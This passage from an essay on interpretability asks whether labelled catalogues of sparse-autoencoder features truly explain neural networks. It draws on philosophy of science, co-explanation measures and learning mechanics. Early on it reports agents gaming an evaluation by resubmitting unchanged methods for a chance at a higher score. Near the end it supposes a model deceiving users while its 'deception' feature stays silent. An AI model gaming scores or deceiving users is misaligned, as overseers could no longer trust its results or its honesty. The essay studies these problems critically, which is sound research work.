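They support the third claim best. An agent that can record everything, change anything and repeat its tests exactly can check thousands of proposed explanations in the time it takes a biologist to grow one culture. Agents such as SAGE already do this for single labels. To do it for explanations of how a network works, they would need a score that rises only when the explanation improves.

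Label scores are not a good enough target for automated agents. Of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents produced, a monitor flagged 39 for cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A feature's simulation score can also change a lot with the choice of example passages, even when the label stays the same. An agent told to maximize that score could raise it quickly without learning anything about the network.

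## Whether a labelled catalogue explains a network

A catalogue whose labels are all accurate could still leave people with little understanding of the network. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask whether counting and sorting all of a model's features is much different from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. For a feature, the training that produced it corresponds to evolution, and its influence on other features and on the output corresponds to the beetles' interactions. Most catalogue entries contain nothing about training and little about other features.

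### Particulars and laws

The comparison draws on a distinction that the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband made in 1894. Nomothetic sciences look for general laws, and idiographic ones describe particular things. A physicist studies a falling stone to find a law for all falling bodies, while a historian of the French Revolution wants to understand that one revolution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that people often class biology as idiographic, and they worry that idiographic work can end up describing things without explaining them. They also write that fields with laws to test have tended to progress faster, though they give no figures.

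Windelband had a higher opinion of idiographic work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Windelband*, he argued that history is a science that captures what is unique and unrepeatable. An individual model is also unique in this sense. Someone deciding whether to release it needs to know whether this model has a hidden objective, and a general law about networks may not settle that.

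But a good history of Paris in 1789 connects what people did with what happened next, rather than only listing who was there. The beetle comparison is therefore a better objection to describing features separately than to describing one particular network.

### Explanatory virtues

Researchers need a way to choose between explanations, because several can seem right at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two groups that studied how the same model performs an algebraic task. Each group's explanation seemed valid, but the mechanisms they proposed contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collected "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, from several traditions in the philosophy of science. They rated four interpretability methods on how well each accounts for these virtues.

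The two authors rated sparse autoencoders high on falsifiability, because anyone can test a dictionary on new activations. They rated them low on unification, which means connecting many different observations, and on appeal to general laws. A dictionary does connect some observations, since it has to describe every activation at its layer. Circuits rated lower on unification, because researchers usually explain one circuit at a time and give no preference to explanations that share parts. Tracing circuits is the usual way to go beyond a list of features, but it doesn't automatically produce a more general account. The ratings are the authors' own judgement, though they published their criteria.

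Dictionaries are also easy to adjust. The physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt his example of the seasons. In a Greek myth, the world turns cold each year because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter Persephone, who has to visit the underworld. The myth predicts that winter comes everywhere at once, so summer in Australia in January refutes it. But a believer could keep the myth by adding a goddess with a different timetable for Australia. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be adjusted this way, because the tilt requires the two hemispheres to have opposite seasons.

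Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) measures how complex E is. Any small change then either fits the data worse or adds more complexity than the better fit is worth.

People can rescue a feature dictionary from a counterexample much as they can rescue the myth. If the feature for words starting with "L" fails to fire on "lion", a larger dictionary can include a "lion" feature, and the old label can stay. Ayonrinde and Jaburi object to enlarging dictionaries or letting more features fire unless there is a clear reason to. They add that some features help to reconstruct activations, but their strengths could be almost anything with little effect on the model's output. Choosing a dictionary by description length discourages needless features, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones affect the output.

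At the opposite extreme, someone could explain an output by listing every calculation the network performed. This account would be causal, completely accurate and easy to test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still consider it a poor explanation, because it simplifies nothing and treats every input separately.

### Co-explanation

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, propose a way to measure how well an explanation connects facts. They start from Bayes' rule, which favours explanations that make the observed data probable. They split the logarithm of that probability into two parts. Descriptiveness is how well the explanation predicts each fact by itself, and co-explanation is how much better it predicts the facts together:

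co-explanation = log P(all data | E) − Σ log P(each datum | E).

Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the difference with electricity and magnetism. One can accurately describe lightning and electric currents, as well as compasses and lodestones, without connecting the two phenomena. The theory of electromagnetism connects them, since it predicts that a moving magnet will produce a current.

The same calculation works for features. Suppose two features each fire on 10% of passages. If we label them separately and assume they are independent, we predict that both will fire on 10% × 10% = 1% of passages. The co-explanation is zero because the joint prediction is the product of the separate ones. Now suppose someone proposes that the second feature fires on 90% of the passages where the first does. Both should then fire on 9% of passages, and each passage where they do adds a gain of log(0.09 / 0.01)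 = log 9, or about 3.2 bits, over the separate labels.

The linked account also takes a risk, because it loses as much whenever one feature fires without the other:

| What happens in a passage | Prediction of separate labels | Prediction of the linked account | Co-explanation of the linked account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features fire | 1% | 9% | +3.17 bits |
| Only the first fires | 9% | 1% | −3.17 bits |
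| Only the second fires | 9% | 1% | −3.17 bits |
| Neither fires | 81% | 89% | +0.14 bits |

If the linked account is right, it gains an average of 0.34 bits per passage over the independent account. If the features are independent, it loses about 0.43 bits per passage. Both accounts predict that each feature fires on 10% of passages, so they describe the individual features equally well. The usual label tests check one feature at a time, so they could not distinguish the two accounts.

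But high co-explanation is not enough for a good explanation. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, so an account that links the two will predict them better together than separately. But as *From Observation to Insight* (2026) notes, a correlation like this doesn't explain what causes the storm. Similarly, a table of how often each pair of features fires together would have high co-explanation, but it would not be causal. It would not be simple either, since a dictionary of 16,384 features would need about 134 million entries. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists make a related mistake by valuing connections too much and simplicity too little.

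The measure also depends on how researchers record the facts. Suppose that, for the same two features, they record whether the first fires and whether the two agree, meaning that both fire or neither does. Under the linked account, the first fires on 10% of passages and the two agree on 98%. For a passage where both fire, multiplying these predictions gives 9.8%, slightly above the joint prediction of 9%. The co-explanation drops from 3.17 bits to −0.12, although the account gives the passage the same probability as before. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the same point with a patient's temperature and blood oxygen.

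This matters for feature dictionaries because their variables change with the dictionary's size and the random seed. Co-explanation can help compare two accounts of the same features. To compare accounts that use different dictionaries, researchers would do better to use both to predict something that doesn't depend on either dictionary, such as the model's output.

### When a label only renames a pattern

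A feature label can restate an observation without explaining it. Suppose an explainer reads the passages where a feature fires and labels the feature "legal contracts". Saying that the feature fired on one of those passages because it is a legal-contracts feature only repeats the observation in fewer words. A candidate for a medical degree in a Molière play gives the same kind of explanation when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

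A label is more informative when people use it to make predictions about new text, because those predictions could be wrong. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes predictive hypotheses from causal ones, which specify what happens after an intervention, and from mechanistic ones, which identify the parts and processes responsible. A label alone provides neither a causal nor a mechanistic hypothesis.

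In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three conditions, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that a pattern of activity represents something. For the contracts feature, they would be:

- **Information.** The feature's strength correlates with whether the text is a contract.
- **Use.** Removing this information makes the model worse at a task that depends on it, such as continuing a contract.
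- **Misrepresentation.** Adding the pattern while the model reads a recipe makes the model more likely to mistake the recipe for a contract.

Ordinary label tests check only the first condition. The other two require interventions, such as replacing Texas features with California features to see whether the model names a different capital. If the contracts feature meets all three conditions, it can help explain why the model wrote "hereinafter" in its next sentence. That explanation identifies a cause of output that the explainer never saw, so it does more than rename the passages.

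The label "legal contracts" doesn't explain how earlier layers recognized the contract or how later layers chose the word "hereinafter". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for a part of the network and for what that part represents, which philosophers call the vehicle and the content. The label gives the content, while the vehicle is the direction in the activations. To trace the steps from contract to "hereinafter", a researcher has to follow the vehicle, because that is what the later layers receive.

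Several mechanisms may fit the results of an intervention. The contracts feature might promote "hereinafter" directly, or it might activate a feature for formal style, which then promotes the word. Suppressing the contracts feature would make the word less likely in either case, so a better experiment would suppress the formal-style feature instead. If the word hardly becomes less likely, the contracts feature probably promotes it directly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends looking for interventions like this one, whose results would differ depending on which mechanism is right.

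Explanatory virtues such as simplicity can't replace causal experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that these virtues do not always single out one explanation, and that a claim about which component carries out a step needs causal evidence.

### Why a list of parts may still help

Defenders of cataloguing can accept most of these criticisms and reply that it is too early to expect theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Adam Shimi, who writes, "At the beginning of every science there's a guy who's just cataloguing rocks." They agree, but add that somebody eventually has to build a theory from the observations. People also catalogue things, such as stamps, without expecting a theory to follow, so even if every science did begin with a catalogue, that would not show that a catalogue of features will lead to a theory.

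A better reply is that explaining a mechanism requires knowing its parts. Williams and colleagues describe a mechanism as a set of entities and activities, organized so that they produce some phenomenon. The features in a dictionary are candidates for the entities. The dictionary doesn't show how they interact or how they are organized, but researchers could not have drawn attribution graphs without features.

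The parts also don't have to be the only correct ones. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and that each level has its own mechanisms. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step when they explain a brain circuit, and still explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of channels in the cell. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This standard is fairer to feature dictionaries than asking whether they contain the network's true parts, but it is also demanding, because few catalogue entries include any evidence from interventions.

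### A biology and a physics of neural networks

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues expect interpretability to become the biology of deep learning, alongside a physics they call learning mechanics. Learning mechanics would be a mathematical theory of how training changes a network. It would describe averages and other broad statistics, not the meaning of individual features, and make numerical predictions that experiments could refute.

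Some researchers want explanations that yield rules like the one theorists found for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a network's weights. Under the standard settings, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. Theorists worked out how to scale the settings with width so that the best rate stays nearly constant, which lets engineers find it on a small network and use it on a large one. Feature catalogues have not yet produced a rule like this.

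Simon and colleagues think each field can give the other problems to work on. A theory of training could help to establish when the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders hold, such as sparsity. In return, interpretability researchers can give theorists specific phenomena to explain. The paper mentions three that theorists have already taken up:

- **Induction heads** are parts of a model's attention that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", they make "Dalloway" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. Theorists have studied how they arise in training.
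- **Fourier features** appear in networks trained on algebraic tasks such as clock arithmetic. The network represents numbers by waves, which works much like turning the hand of a clock. Eight hours is a turn of 240 degrees and seven hours is 210. Together they make 450 degrees, which leaves the hand at 90 degrees, or three o'clock.
- **The geometry of features** means the shapes that related concepts form in the activations. The days of the week, for example, can form a circle. Theorists have connected such shapes to correlations in the training data.

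The last case shows how a theory could explain more than a catalogue does. Suppose that how often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, with December next to January. Every month then relates to the others in the same way, so a circle is a natural way to represent them. This single pattern would explain the arrangement of all twelve months, which twelve separate labels would not describe.

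These examples are good evidence that careful description can lead to theory, but weaker evidence that large labelled catalogues can. Researchers discovered induction heads and Fourier features by studying small networks closely, without automatic labels. The circles are a better example, because researchers found them by grouping the features of sparse autoencoders. But they grouped the features by comparing their directions, so the labels were not essential.

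Learning mechanics could still answer the first half of the beetle objection. Simon and colleagues hope it will explain how the mechanisms inside networks came about, as evolution did for those in biology. That is a long way off. Their open problems include how to define a feature mathematically and whether sparse features arise because training favours simple solutions.

### Whether features can be described one at a time

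A catalogue describes each feature separately, as if its meaning did not depend on the others. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) examines this idea using two theories of word meaning. Holism is the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words, while atomism is the view that each word has its meaning regardless of the others. Language models seem to fit holism, because they represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers. Grindrod argues that a flat list of labelled features suggests atomism, since it contains little about how the features are related.

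Features might instead be the ingredients of word meanings. "King", for example, might be a combination of masculine, royal and leader. An obvious argument for this is that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding up features, so the features must be its parts. Grindrod replies that accurate reconstruction doesn't show that features are units of meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the strips would be identical. The same strip could help to rebuild many different words without being part of what those words mean.

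Real features don't look much like ingredients either. Grindrod looks at the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, using the small dictionary from *Towards Monosemanticity*. Four features contribute noticeably. One fires on forms of "grow", one on words ending in "-ing", one on words that predict "me" or "myself", and one on verbs related to the body. The first provides nearly all of the word's core meaning, so the dictionary has hardly broken that meaning down. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean. Most words activate more features, and some of those are hard to connect with the word's meaning.

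Grindrod concludes that features are better understood as units alongside words, in one network of similarities. Two models could then capture the same meanings even if their activations had different lengths, as long as each item had the same neighbours in both. This suggests comparing dictionaries by which features are close to each other, as well as by matching directions. Comparing neighbours would not help much with a feature that has no counterpart in the other dictionary.

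Grindrod acknowledges that this view allows infinitely many possible features, since there is always another direction between any two, and that so many would be hard to arrange in a network. Grindrod answers that most of these directions probably mean nothing. There is no reason to expect a meaningful feature halfway between one for salt and one for air conditioning.

Holism about meaning doesn't prevent researchers from studying a single feature, because they can measure when it fires and what changes when they suppress it without deciding what its meaning depends on. But holism makes some labels incomplete. If a "Lily" feature has absorbed that name from a feature for women's names, an accurate label for the general feature would be "women's names other than Lily", which makes sense only to someone who knows about the other feature. Catalogues could deal with this by listing each feature's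 neighbours and known exceptions.

### Signs of preparation or substitution

How researchers use catalogues can indicate whether cataloguing is preparing for explanation or replacing it. The best sign of preparation would be someone predicting a regularity before looking it up. For example, a theorist could use the statistics of a training text to predict which groups of concepts will form circles in a new model, and publish the list before anyone trains a dictionary for that model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* similarly says that a proposed mechanism should make predictions beyond the data used to construct it and identify the conditions under which the regularity fails.

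Peng, Kleinberg and Garg made a start on this when they predicted that common features would survive in larger dictionaries and then checked. But their theory concerns what autoencoders recover, not how a network computes its output. The attention features that rise and fall every two layers in Gemma 2 are closer to a fact about the network. Predicting that pattern from the model's design, and its absence in Llama, would have been a small example of what is needed.

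How researchers respond to a failed prediction is another sign of whether a catalogue explains the network. Suppose a catalogue has a feature labelled "deception" and the model deceives a user while the feature is inactive. Researchers who want an explanation would ask what produced the deception and whether the model ever used the feature as they had assumed. If they only train a larger dictionary, find a second feature that was active and label it "subtle deception", they still don't know why the prediction failed. A larger dictionary can still be the right response if the new feature also predicts other cases nobody has examined.

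The contents of the entries matter too. Harvard's spectral classes became much more informative when astronomers plotted them against luminosity in the Hertzsprung–Russell diagram. Feature catalogues will become more informative in a similar way if researchers start adding measurements that a theory calls for, such as the training step at which each feature appears. Releases whose main advance is a larger number of features probably don't have this effect.

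Readers who accept Anderson's argument that correlation is enough may not mind if catalogues replace explanations, but they should still want to know whether the catalogue works. For example, a company that cites an inactive "deception" feature as evidence that its model is honest should be able to show how often the model deceives people while that feature is inactive.
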